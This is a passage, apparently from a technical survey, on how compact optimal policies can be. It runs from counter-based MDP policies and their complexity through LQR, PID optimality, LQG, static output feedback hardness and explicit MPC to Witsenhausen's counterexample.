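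WaterWorld is a continuous task, so Varricchione and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method for training neural-network policies. The agent touches eight numbered balls, and the machine pushes 0 or 1 for each, depending on whether its number is even or odd. The agent must then touch balls labelled 0 and 1 in the order in which the symbols come off the stack. An agent that saw the top symbol learned the task on both a 17 × 17 and a 20 × 20 map, while PPO without the machine did poorly on both. A recurrent network, which has a learned memory, improved on the smaller map but not on the larger one. The agents without the machine had to learn what to remember, so the comparison measures the benefit of being given a correct memory more than the benefit of reading only its top.

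### Dividing a counter into intervals

The top symbol of a one-symbol stack shows only whether a counter is zero. A policy often needs slightly more information. Ajdarów and colleagues study policies for one-counter MDPs that depend on the current state and the interval containing the counter value. A run ends when the counter reaches zero, as when a battery runs out. In bounded one-counter MDPs, it also ends when the counter reaches an upper limit r. The agent tries to reach a target state, either at any time during the run or exactly when the counter reaches zero.

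An open-ended interval policy divides the counter values into finitely many intervals. The last interval has no upper end unless the counter has a limit. A cyclic interval policy repeats a division into intervals with a fixed period, so it acts the same way at counter values that differ by a multiple of that period.

For example, suppose the counter holds the number of attempts that an agent has left. Action a succeeds with probability 1/2, and if it fails the agent can try again. Action b succeeds with probability 3/4, but a failure is final. With two attempts left, the best policy uses a and then, if a fails, b, which succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. For any number of attempts, it is optimal to use b when the counter is 1 and a when it is 2 or more. This is an open-ended interval policy with two intervals, {1} and [2, ∞). With ten attempts, it fails with probability 1/2048.

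A policy that ignores the counter does worse. With two attempts, always using a succeeds with probability 3/4, and so does always using b. Flipping a fair coin at each attempt to choose between them succeeds with probability 25/32, the best possible without the counter or other memory. As in partially observable MDPs, randomness partly compensates for what the agent cannot see.

Two intervals can replace a very large Mealy machine. In another example, the counter rises for a random number of steps and then falls, and the agent has to switch actions when the counter is 1. An interval policy again only has to distinguish 1 from all other values. A Mealy machine that cannot see the counter needs r − 1 memory states for a limit of r, or 999,999 for a limit of one million. Without a limit, no Mealy machine is enough.

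Cyclic policies suit tasks that depend on remainders. Suppose the agent must choose one of two lamps. At each step, the chosen lamp switches between red and green and uses one unit of charge. The agent wins if its lamp is green when the charge runs out. If the first lamp starts green and the second starts red, the agent should choose the first when the charge is even and the second when it is odd. No open-ended policy with finitely many intervals does this for every amount of charge, but a cyclic policy with period 2 does. A Mealy machine can implement any cyclic policy by tracking the remainder.

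In a bounded one-counter MDP, interval policies lose nothing in principle, because each counter value can have its own interval. But this may take as many as r − 1 intervals, which is exponential in the number of digits of r. Without a limit on the counter, interval policies can come arbitrarily close to the best probability but do not always attain it, even if an optimal policy exists. In solvency games, for example, an investor repeatedly chooses among gambles and tries not to go bankrupt. Berger, Kapur, Schulman and Vazirani studied "rich man's strategies", which always choose the same gamble above some level of wealth, and showed that such a strategy is not always optimal for any choice of gamble and level. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) covers optimal policies that repeat with a fixed period and ones that never settle into a period.

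To check an interval policy, an algorithm has to compute its success probability in a Markov chain that is infinite or exponentially large. Ajdarów and colleagues shrink the chain by keeping a few counter values per interval and moving between them in jumps that double in size. For the interval from 1 to 7, they keep 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. From 1 the smaller chain goes to 0 or 2, from 2 to 0 or 4, and from 4 to 0 or 8. For an interval of 1,048,575 values, they keep 39.

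The probabilities in the smaller chain can be irrational. In one example, the counter falls from 8 to 7 with probability 1/4 and rises to 9 with probability 1/2. After rising, it has to come down two levels to reach 7, so the probability x of getting from 8 to 7 satisfies x = 1/4 + x²/2. The smaller solution gives x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. In general, the probabilities solve a system of quadratic equations whose size is polynomial in the number of digits of the interval bounds.

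The table gives upper bounds on the difficulty of checking whether a given policy succeeds with at least a given probability, and of deciding whether such a policy exists. In the second problem, the user supplies either the intervals or limits on their number and length.

| | Counter with a limit | Counter without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given policy | P with a PosSLP oracle | co-ETR |
| Decide whether a pure policy exists | NP with a PosSLP oracle | NP with an ETR oracle |
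| Decide whether a randomised policy exists | NP with an ETR oracle | PSPACE |

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the result of a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. The result may have exponentially many digits. ETR, the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and co-ETR is the class of their complements. All these problems can be solved in polynomial space.

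Even checking a policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is at least a given integer, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Deciding whether a good policy exists is NP-hard when the agent has to reach its target exactly as the counter hits zero, even if the policy may use only one interval.

It is not known whether any algorithm can solve this last problem when policies are unrestricted and the counter has no limit. Such an algorithm would also solve the positivity problem, an open problem in number theory, which is to decide whether every term of a given linear recurrence is non-negative. Limiting the number of intervals in the policy makes the problem decidable, but a negative answer does not rule out a better policy with more intervals.

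## When is a linear or PID controller optimal?

A table cannot list every state of a robot arm, because joint angles and speeds are real numbers. But for a large class of control problems, an optimal policy is just a small matrix. Engineers more often use the PID controller, which has three adjustable numbers and is optimal for only some plants (the systems being controlled).

A control problem is an MDP whose state x and action u are vectors of real numbers. Engineers call the action the input, and they usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In the simplest problems, the dynamics are deterministic, the policy has access to the whole state, and the input has no limits.

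### The linear quadratic regulator

In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), taking action u in state x leads to state Ax + Bu and has cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where A, B, Q and R are fixed matrices. The first cost term penalises distance from the target state, which is zero, and the second penalises large actions.

With one state variable, one input and all coefficients equal to 1, the next state is x + u and a step costs x² + u². Starting from x = 1, an agent that does nothing pays 1 at every step forever. An agent that jumps straight to 0 pays 2 in total, 1 for the state and 1 for the input. The best policy goes only part of the way at each step. Its cost V satisfies the Bellman equation

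V(x) = min over u of [ x² + u² + V(x + u) ].

Doubling x and every later input quadruples the cost, so V(x) = Px² for some number P. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives u = −Kx with K = P/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or

P² = P + 1.

The solutions are about 1.618 and −0.618. A cost cannot be negative, so P is about 1.618 and K is about 0.618. The optimal policy removes about 62% of the remaining distance at each step.

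The contraction argument does not apply without discounting, but another argument shows that no policy is better than u = −0.618x. For any input u, x² + u² + P(x + u)² is at least Px². Summing this inequality over n steps shows that the cost so far plus P times the square of the current state is at least P times the square of the starting state. A policy with a finite total cost must bring the state to 0, so its total cost from a starting state x is at least Px², even if it uses memory or randomness. The policy u = −0.618x makes the inequality an equality at every step, so its total cost is exactly Px².

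With a deadline, the best gain depends on the time left, as in earlier examples. It is 0 with one step left, 0.5 with two, 0.6 with three and 0.615 with four, and it approaches 0.618 as the number of steps grows.

The same calculation with matrices gives the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and the optimal policy is u = −Kx with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. In continuous time, the plant is ẋ = Ax + Bu, where the dot means the rate of change. The equation becomes AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, and K = R⁻¹BᵀP. Gießler, Jané-Soneira and Hohmann (2026), in *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control*, state the two assumptions behind this result. The input must be able to stabilise every unstable part of the plant, and every unstable part must affect the cost.

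Without the second assumption, a policy could ignore an unstable motion because the motion adds nothing to the cost (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). Suppose the next state is 2x + u and the cost is u², which depends only on the input. Setting u = 0 has zero cost and is therefore optimal, although the state doubles at every step. The Riccati equation has two solutions, P = 0 for this policy and P = 3 for u = −1.5x, which is the lowest-cost policy that brings the state to 0.

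The matrix K has one entry for each pair of a state variable and an input. A linear model of an arm with seven joints has 14 state variables (seven angles and seven speeds) and seven inputs, so K has 98 entries. A table that divided each state variable into ten intervals would need 10¹⁴ rows. The entries also need few digits. In the scalar example, rounding K to 0.6 raises the cost by less than 0.1%.

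### What a PID controller remembers

A PID controller does not read the state. It reads the error e, which is the target value minus the measured output, and sets

u = k_p e + k_i ∫e dt + k_d ė.

A computer that runs a PID controller with time steps of length h stores the accumulated error and the previous error. At each step it adds h times the current error e to the accumulated error, and it estimates ė as the change in the error divided by h. The policy therefore consists of three gains and a memory of two real numbers, which it updates as a Mealy machine updates its finite memory.

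An integral term, which acts on the accumulated error, is useful when something the model leaves out pushes on the plant. With a constant disturbance d, the scalar plant's next state is x + u + d. The policy u = −0.618x then settles where 0.618x = d, so the state stays at 1.618d instead of reaching the target. An integral term keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance. Lee calculates that for a moving body under a constant push d, the accumulated error settles at a value of size d/k_i and stays there after the error has returned to zero.

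### Plants for which PID is optimal

Consider a body whose acceleration equals the input. This is a second-order plant, because the input sets the second derivative of the position. Its state consists of the position error and the velocity error, so LQR gives one gain for each, which makes a PD controller. If the cost weights are q_p for the position error, q_v for the velocity error and r for the input, Lee finds

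k_p = √(q_p/r) and k_d = √(q_v/r + 2√(q_p/r)).

To obtain PID, Lee adds the accumulated error as a third state variable. LQR then gives gains for the three PID terms, which are the accumulated error, the error and its rate of change. If all weights are 1, solving the Riccati equation gives k_i = 1 and k_p = k_d = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

*Reinterpreting PID Controller From the Perspective of State Feedback* (2024) splits a PID controller for a second-order plant into PD feedback, with proportional gain a₀ and derivative gain a₁, and an estimator of all unmodelled disturbances that works at speed ω. The PID gains are then k_d = a₁ + ω, k_p = a₀ + ωa₁ and k_i = ωa₀. The optimal gains above correspond to a₀ = 1, a₁ = √2 and ω = 1. These values of a₀ and a₁ are also the optimal PD gains when velocity is not penalized.

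Teppa-Garran, Bohórquez and Garcia (2025), in *Optimal tuning of PID-type controllers*, prove the equivalence for plants of any order n. They assume that the plant is linear with known coefficients, that its equation contains no derivatives of the input, and that the target is constant. Their cost penalises how fast the input changes instead of its size, because holding a plant at a nonzero target often takes a constant nonzero input, whose square would integrate to an infinite cost. The optimal policy has n + 1 gains, one for the error, one for its integral and n − 1 for its derivatives. This is PI for a first-order plant and PID for a second-order one. For example, if ẏ = −y + u and the cost is the integral of e² + ė² + u̇², the optimal policy is u = e + ∫e dt.

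A designer usually chooses the weights in the cost to get a desired behaviour, so calling the controller "optimal" can mean little. Teppa-Garran and colleagues first choose the overshoot and settling time, then compute the weights that make the controller optimal. Some sensible controllers are not optimal for any cost of this form. For the plant ẏ = −2y + u, the policy u = ∫e dt reaches every constant target, but it would need a negative weight on ė². The accumulated error is also included in the cost partly for design reasons. Gießler and colleagues point out that if the cost contains only the tracking error and the input, the optimal policy has to know the future values of the target.

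Adding a derivative term can make a PI controller optimal, as in a simulated power converter whose state consists of a voltage and a current. The policy has to hold the voltage at a target. In Gießler and colleagues' design, the optimal gains are about 0.41 for the voltage, 1.16 for the current and 10 for the accumulated error. A PI controller that reads only the voltage is strictly worse because its gain for the current is effectively 0. A PID controller can match the optimal policy because its derivative term uses the voltage's rate of change, which depends on the current.

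In *Optimal PID Controller Design Using Standard Optimal Control Techniques*, O'Brien and Howe (2008) tested PID gains designed with LQR on a ball that rolls along a tilting beam. The real plant is fourth-order, but its motor responds much faster than the ball, so they modelled it as second-order. The table compares their best result from each design method.

| Method | Sum of squared errors | Sum of squared voltages | Settling time |
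|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning rules | 125.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 s |
| Designer specifies the response | 45.6 | 32.6 | 6.3 s |
| LQR | 42.3 | 14.5 | 6.1 s |

LQR had a slightly smaller error than the second method and used less than half the control energy. The comparison included eleven LQR designs and eight of the second method, so part of the gap may come from LQR's extra tuning.

### Why the integrator is necessary

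An LQR policy that doesn't use the accumulated error can still hold a plant at a target if it adds the right constant input. A robot arm, for example, can apply the torque that balances gravity. But if the true torque is 10 and the model predicts 9, a PD controller with k_p = 5 that adds the predicted torque settles with an error of (10 − 9)/5 = 0.2.

A policy that reads only the error e needs an integrator to remove such offsets. Let the policy's memory w change at the rate Fw + Ge, and let its output be Hw + Je. Suppose that it holds a body exactly at the target against a constant nonzero force d. Once everything has settled, e is 0, so Fw = 0 and Hw = −d. Since d is not 0, w is not 0 either, so F sends a nonzero vector to zero. Part of the memory therefore changes only in response to an error, which makes that part an integrator.

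*The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) proves more generally that if a linear policy keeps the error at zero in the long run even when the plant's parameters vary slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a model of whatever generates the targets and disturbances. For constant targets and disturbances, this model is an integrator, because a constant's rate of change is zero. A disturbance that oscillates at a fixed frequency requires an oscillator of that frequency, which a PID controller lacks.

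The principle also gives a lower bound on memory. Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018) restates it for finite sets of states. He assumes that the system always settles into perfect tracking, that errors are the only outside influence on the policy's memory, and that different generator states produce different sequences of memory states. Under these assumptions, no two generator states can share a memory state. A policy therefore needs at least twelve memory states to track a signal whose generator cycles through twelve states.

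*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) proves that the model is necessary for plants with several inputs and outputs by considering target signals. It notes that the condition may be too strong if there are disturbances but no targets to follow.

*Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) argues that integral control succeeded because its model needs no calibration. The same integrator can produce any constant signal, whereas a model of an oscillation needs the right frequency. An integrator is therefore much easier to use in a factory, where nobody knows the exact friction or load.

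### Forces that nobody has modelled

LQR needs a model of the plant. Another line of work asks whether fixed PID gains can control a plant that is mostly unknown. Zhao and Guo (2016), in *On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, consider a moving body whose acceleration is u + f(x, ẋ). The force f can be any function of position and velocity that changes at a rate of at most L. They give explicit gains that bring the body to any target from any start, for every such f. Choose a above both 5L and 5, and ε between 0 and 1/4. Then

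k_i = ε(1 + ε)a, k_p = ε(1 + ε) + (1 + 2ε)a, and k_d = a + 1 + 2ε.

For L = 2, a = 11 and ε = 0.1, the gains are 1.21 for the integral, 13.31 for the error and 12.2 for its rate of change.

This theorem is about stability and tracking, not optimality. Suppose f is zero, the body starts at rest one unit from the target, and all cost weights are 1. The optimal gains of 1, 2.41 and 2.41 give a total cost of 4.8, while the gains from Zhao and Guo's formula give 13.1. But if f is x + 1.73ẋ, which has L = 2, the gains that are optimal for f = 0 make the error grow without limit, while Zhao and Guo's gains still bring the body to its target.

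*Towards a Theoretical Foundation of PID Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Zhao and Guo, 2020) allows the input itself to act in an unknown, nonlinear way. The designer needs only upper bounds L₁ and L₂ on how strongly the acceleration depends on position and velocity, and a positive lower bound b on how strongly it responds to the input. The error shrinks exponentially if, for example, k_p and k_d are equal and at least 2k_i + (2L₁ + 2L₂ + 1)/b.

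Xiang and Zhao (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient PID Gain Regions for Global Stabilization*, come close to a complete answer for a similar class of plants. In their setting, L₁ limits how strongly the force pushes the body further away as it moves from the target, and L₂ limits how strongly it speeds up a moving body. With the input's strength scaled to be at least 1, any gains that work for every such plant must satisfy k_p > L₁, k_d > L₂, k_i > 0 and

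(k_p − L₁)(k_d − L₂) > k_i.

This condition is the usual stability test for the linear force L₁x + L₂ẋ. Gains are provably sufficient if the left side exceeds k_i by more than 2L₂√(k_i(k_d + L₂)). For example, if L₁ and L₂ are 1 and k_p and k_d are 4, every positive k_i up to about 2.27 works, and no k_i of 9 or more does. This result does not settle the values in between. Under extra assumptions, which hold for linear forces with symmetric matrices, every positive k_i below 9 works.

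### Plants of third order and above

PID can fail completely on a third-order plant, even one that LQR handles easily. Suppose the input sets the third derivative of the position, so y‴ = u. With a PID controller, the accumulated error evolves as a sum of exponentials whose rates are the roots of

s⁴ + k_d s² + k_p s + k_i = 0.

When a PID controller is applied to the system y‴ = u, the closed-loop characteristic polynomial has no s³ term, so its roots add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. No choice of gains therefore makes the error die out from every starting state. If the weights on y, ẏ, ÿ and u are all 1, the optimal policy is u = −y − 2.41ẏ − 2.41ÿ. This policy stabilizes the system because it uses the acceleration ÿ, which PID does not use.

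Zhao and Guo proved that this failure is general. For any PID gains and any L above zero, there is a third-order plant on which the error becomes unbounded, with an unknown force whose rate of change with the state is at most L. One example is a force equal to L times the acceleration. The roots of the closed-loop characteristic polynomial then add up to L, so at least one has a positive real part. Zhao and Guo also showed that PID can fail on second-order plants if the force grows faster than linearly, even when the designer knows the force exactly. From some starting points, the error never shrinks below its initial size and the solution exists only for a finite time.

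One remedy is to add the missing derivatives, as Teppa-Garran and colleagues do for linear plants. *Extended PID Control of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2019) studies this approach for a general class of unknown plants with one input and one output. Each extra derivative adds a gain, and higher derivatives are harder to measure accurately because differentiation amplifies sensor noise. O'Brien and Howe suggest two ways to keep only three gains. A designer can approximate the plant with a second-order one and find the optimal PID controller for it, or find the optimal policy for the full plant and approximate that policy with a PID controller. Either way, the resulting controller is generally not optimal for the original plant.

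The wide use of PID controllers doesn't show that they can express optimal policies. Zhao and Guo's 2016 paper reports that more than 95% of the control loops in process industries are of PID type, and that most are PI. Zhao and Guo's 2020 paper cites reports that most PID loops in practice are poorly tuned, so they are probably not even the best PID controllers for their plants. O'Brien and Howe attribute PID's popularity to its simple structure, the distinct effect of each term, established use, and engineers' preference for improving a method they already have. None of these reasons shows how much a better policy would improve performance.

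### Learning the gains

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) treats a PID controller as a network with three weights and trains it on observed transitions and their costs, without a model of the plant or an existing controller to imitate. Under its assumptions, exactly one set of gains minimises the cost of a single step, and gradient descent finds it. Those gains may not minimise the total cost. In the scalar LQR example, if the one-step cost is u² plus h times the square of the next state, the gain that minimises it is h/(1 + h), which is 0.5 for h = 1. It equals the long-run optimum of 0.618 only if h is 1.618, the solution of the Riccati equation.

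Gießler and colleagues learn the gains that minimise the total cost, but their policy uses the whole state as well as the accumulated error. In a noise-free simulation of the power converter, ten samples taken over one second were enough to recover the optimal gains almost exactly. They also prove that a form of gradient descent reaches the optimum from any gains that stabilise the plant. PI controllers lack this guarantee because their stabilising gains can form several separate regions, and a gradient method that starts in one cannot cross to a better one. Restricting the policy to fewer numbers can therefore make the best one harder to find.

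A learned policy that acts through PID controllers is not necessarily small. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026), a neural network reads six signals at each time step and sets the gains of two PID controllers, one for steering and one for speed. The network has about 26,000 weights and outputs six gains, each within a fixed range.

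## What happens to the optimal controller under limits or partial information?

In the linear quadratic regulator, the optimal policy is a single matrix because the agent sees the whole state, can apply any input and makes every decision itself. If any of these conditions fails, the optimal policy can be much more complicated, even with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. It may need memory, separate formulas for many regions of the state space, or a function that no finite formula describes.

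### Noisy measurements

Suppose the agent sees only a measurement y = Cx + v and the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where v and w are random noise. If both noises are Gaussian and the agent minimises its long-run average cost, this is the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. It is a POMDP with real-valued states, so the agent can act optimally by using only its belief about the state. This belief stays Gaussian if it starts Gaussian. Its covariance does not depend on what the agent measures or does, and it settles to a constant. The agent therefore has to remember only the mean x̂, which has one number for each state variable.

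The optimal policy is u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is the agent's estimate of the state and K is the same gain as in LQR without noise. The agent updates x̂ with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction by a gain L times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. Two separate Riccati equations give K and L, as *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) recounts. Only K depends on the cost, and only L depends on the noise. Engineers call this the separation principle. It holds because the agent knows how far each action shifts the state, so its actions don't affect the accuracy of later estimates, and it has no reason to act in order to learn.

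For example, the scalar plant from the previous section has next state x + u and cost x² + u² per step. If noise of variance 1 is added to both the state and the measurement, the filter's Riccati equation is again P² = P + 1, so L is 0.618, the same as K. At each step the agent replaces x̂ with 0.146x̂ + 0.618y and applies u = −0.618x̂. Its average cost per step is √5, or about 2.24, compared with 1.62 for an agent that sees the state exactly.

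For the seven-joint robot arm, if sensors measure only the seven angles, the LQG policy needs a memory of 14 real numbers. It uses three matrices to update the memory, feed in the measurements and produce the control inputs. Together they have 392 entries, compared with 98 in the LQR gain matrix.

### Doing without the memory

A static output feedback policy has no memory and applies u = Ky, where K is a fixed matrix and y is the current measurement. In the noisy scalar example, the best such policy is about u = −0.41y, and its average cost of 2.26 is 1% above the optimum.

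Some plants cannot be stabilised without memory. Suppose the input sets the acceleration of a body and the agent measures only its position x relative to the target. Under u = −kx, the motion depends on the roots of s² + k = 0. These add up to zero, so they cannot both have negative real parts, and no k brings the body to rest at the target. Remembering one number is enough to fix this. If the memory w changes at the rate x − 3w and the agent applies u = 2w − x, the body settles at the target. *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) notes that static output feedback typically performs poorly, whereas a stabilising policy with memory always exists under standard assumptions and is easy to find.

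Static gains are much harder to find. For a continuous-time plant, a static gain K is stabilising if every eigenvalue of A + BKC has a negative real part. Efficient algorithms have long existed for deciding whether such a gain exists when the agent sees the whole state. The general case was one of the best-known open problems in control theory until 2026, when several groups proved it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. Finding the best gain is at least as hard if the cost penalises every unstable motion, because only stabilising gains then have a finite cost.

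Löfberg (2026), in *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard*, explains why earlier results had not settled whether the problem is NP-hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis had proved NP-hardness when each gain must lie in a given interval, but that restriction makes the problem NP-hard even when the agent sees the whole state. Without the restriction, the whole-state problem is easy.

Löfberg's proof starts from an ordering puzzle called Betweenness. Given n items and m triples (a, b, c), the task is to put the items in an order where b lies between a and c in every triple. The proof constructs a plant with one input and one measurement per item, and reads the gain on each measurement as the item's position on a line. For each triple it writes a cubic polynomial whose roots can all have negative real parts only if

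N(x_b − x_a)(x_c − x_b) > 1,

where N is a positive constant. This requires x_b to lie between x_a and x_c. Another n cubics keep the positions between 0 and N. Löfberg then combines all the cubics into one plant with 6(m + n) state variables, shifting them to widely separated frequencies so that they barely affect one another. A stabilising gain exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization*, proved that output feedback stabilization is NP-hard in both continuous and discrete time, even when all the numbers in the plant are small. ChatGPT 5.6 produced a proof in one attempt, and Ahmadi and colleagues then worked with the model to simplify it. Liu (2026), in *Computational complexity of static output feedback stabilization*, showed that the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial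 equations and inequalities has a real solution. Liu also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for plants where a fixed number of combinations of the gains determines the closed-loop behaviour. This covers, for example, all plants with two inputs and three measurements, however many state variables they have.

A static gain can also be very long to write down, even though it is only a matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues construct plants that have stabilising gains, but no polynomial-time algorithm can write one out as a list of fractions. Liu shows how numbers this long can arise, using a construction that forces a series of gains to start near 5 and each to be roughly the square of the one before. After h squarings, the gain has more than 2ʰ binary digits, or over a trillion for h = 40. Short gains can also be hard to find. In another family of plants that Liu constructs, every plant that can be stabilised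 has a stabilising gain whose entries are all 1 or −1, and the gain still works if its entries are slightly off, but deciding whether such a gain exists is NP-hard.

### Limits on the input

Now suppose that the agent sees the whole state but its input is limited, as in any real motor. In the noise-free scalar example, let u lie between −1 and 1. The LQR policy u = −0.618x stays within these limits when x is between −1.618 and 1.618. Outside that range, the optimal policy is to push toward zero as hard as the limits allow. For x above 1.618, a push slightly weaker than u = −1 reduces the input cost at a rate of 2, but it leaves the next state further from zero. This raises the optimal cost from the next state at a rate of at least 2 × 1.618 × 0.618 = 2, so the weaker push does not reduce the total cost. The policy therefore has three pieces, and it is simpler than its cost function, which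 needs a new quadratic formula for each further unit of distance from zero.

Clipping the unconstrained optimal policy to the input limits is not always optimal. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + u, and the agent has two steps to minimize the sum of the squares of both inputs and the final state. Without limits, it would apply −x/18 and then −x/9. The second input is larger because the system halves the effect of the first. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the second input reaches its limit when x is 9. For x between 9 and 18, the optimal first input is larger in magnitude than x/18 to make up for the limited second input, but the clipped policy still applies −x/18.

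| Starting state x | Input now | Next input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | −x/18 | −x/9 |
| 9 to 14 | 0.4 − x/10 | −1 |
| Above 14 | −1 | −1 |

Negative states mirror these, so the law for the first input has five pieces. At x = 14 the optimal input is −1, but the cut-off LQR-style formula gives only −0.78.

Model predictive control (MPC) applies this kind of planning repeatedly. At each step the agent plans its next N inputs within the limits, applies the first one and plans again. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear limits on inputs and states, each plan solves a quadratic program. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos showed in 2002 how to solve this program in advance for every state. If we know which limits the optimal plan reaches, we can find its inputs by solving linear equations, so they are an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). The states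 for which the plan reaches the same limits form a region with flat sides. The resulting policy, called explicit MPC, is a list of regions with one affine formula for each.

This list can be very long. In the two-step example, each input can be free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit, which gives nine combinations, of which five occur. With 20 planned inputs there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, though most may never occur. With its single state variable, the example has only 2N + 1 regions for N steps, but the number of regions can grow much faster with more state variables. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that it grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the number of inputs and the number of constraints, even after designers merge regions that share a formula.

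The exponential growth comes from writing the policy as a list. An agent can instead solve the quadratic program at each step, which takes time polynomial in the program's size. A short algorithm can thus compute the same policy reasonably fast. Liberatore showed that for some factored MDPs, by contrast, every representation of the policy may have to be long. Explicit MPC uses more storage to compute actions faster.

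### Neural networks instead of lists

A third way to represent the policy is a neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network computes a piecewise affine function, which is why *On Training and Evaluation of Neural Network Approaches for Model Predictive Control* (2020) considers these networks well suited to MPC. The five-piece law above needs only a linear term and four ReLUs, one for each point where the slope changes.

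A deep ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than units. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, which folds the interval in half. Applying it 20 times in a row takes 40 ReLUs and gives over a million pieces. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) points out that the number of regions a network can represent grows exponentially with the number of layers, as long as each layer is at least as wide as the input.

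This does not prove that a small network can represent a given MPC law. The million pieces of the folded function come from one repeated rule, but the regions of an MPC law may have no such pattern. An exact network always exists, because every continuous piecewise affine function is a difference of two maxima of affine functions, and ReLUs can compute maxima. But according to *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, the known size conditions for exact networks depend on the number of regions, so they do not guarantee a more compact representation.

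For networks that only approximate the controller, the paper cites a general bound that does not involve regions. If the function has n inputs and cannot change faster than a fixed rate, a network of width W and depth D can achieve an error of roughly (W²D²)^(−1/n), ignoring constants and a logarithm. Halving this bound requires W²D² to grow by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is 16,384 for the robot arm's 14 state variables. The bound holds for every such function, so a particular MPC law may need a much smaller network.

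### Two agents that cannot share what they know

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen changed the assumption that one agent makes every decision. His problem has a single state variable and two steps. The initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees x₀ exactly and adds an input u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second agent sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise of variance 1, and subtracts an input u₂. Together they minimise the expected value of

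k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The first agent has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second agent is not penalized for acting but cannot see the state exactly. If the second agent also knew x₀, it could work out x₁ and cancel it exactly. Zhu and Başar (2026) point out in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that linear policies would then be optimal and the cost would be zero.

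Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5, where two very different linear policies achieve the best linear cost of 0.96. In one, the first agent keeps about 96% of the state and leaves nearly all the control to the second. In the other, the first agent keeps only about 4% and incurs the control cost of removing the rest.

A simple nonlinear policy has less than half the cost. The first agent moves the state to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared move is 50 × (1 − √(2/π)), or about 10.1, which gives a cost of 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.404. The second agent can then almost always tell 5 from −5 despite noise of variance 1. The first agent's move serves as a signal that determines how much the second can learn, whereas in the LQG problem the agent had no reason to act in order to learn.

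More levels reduce the cost further, because the first agent does not have to move the state as far. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) uses seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8. Neighbouring levels are about 6.5 apart, so the second agent confuses them only when the noise exceeds about 3.2 standard deviations. Lee, Lau and Ho had already found that slightly sloped steps are better than flat ones. The lowest costs come from numerical searches that assume no particular shape, in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* by Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) and *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* by Tseng. Tseng's result is very close to the record set by a 2017 algorithm.

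| First agent's policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear | 0.96 |
| Two levels | 0.4043 |
| Seven flat steps | 0.1712 |
| Seven slightly sloped steps | 0.1673 |
| Search by Kron and colleagues | 0.16692 |
| Tseng's search | 0.16690 |

No one has found the exact optimum, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, did establish exactly when linear policies are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at least

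(2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that solves σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. For σ = 5 this threshold is about 1.98, almost ten times the usual k of 0.2.

The proof relies on very rare, extreme initial states. Under linear policies, the second agent's average error grows in proportion to the state. For extreme enough states, the agents do better if the first moves every state above some large T to one fixed point just beyond T, and the second treats any reading near that point as exactly that point. This works if ordinary states almost never produce such readings. The improvement can be too small for a numerical search to detect. Lu and Li's searches found a policy better than the best linear one at only 39 of the 106 parameter settings they tested below the boundary. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* had computed linear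 policies for k = 1 and σ = 5 and described linear policies as optimal there, but the theorem shows that the optimal policy is nonlinear.

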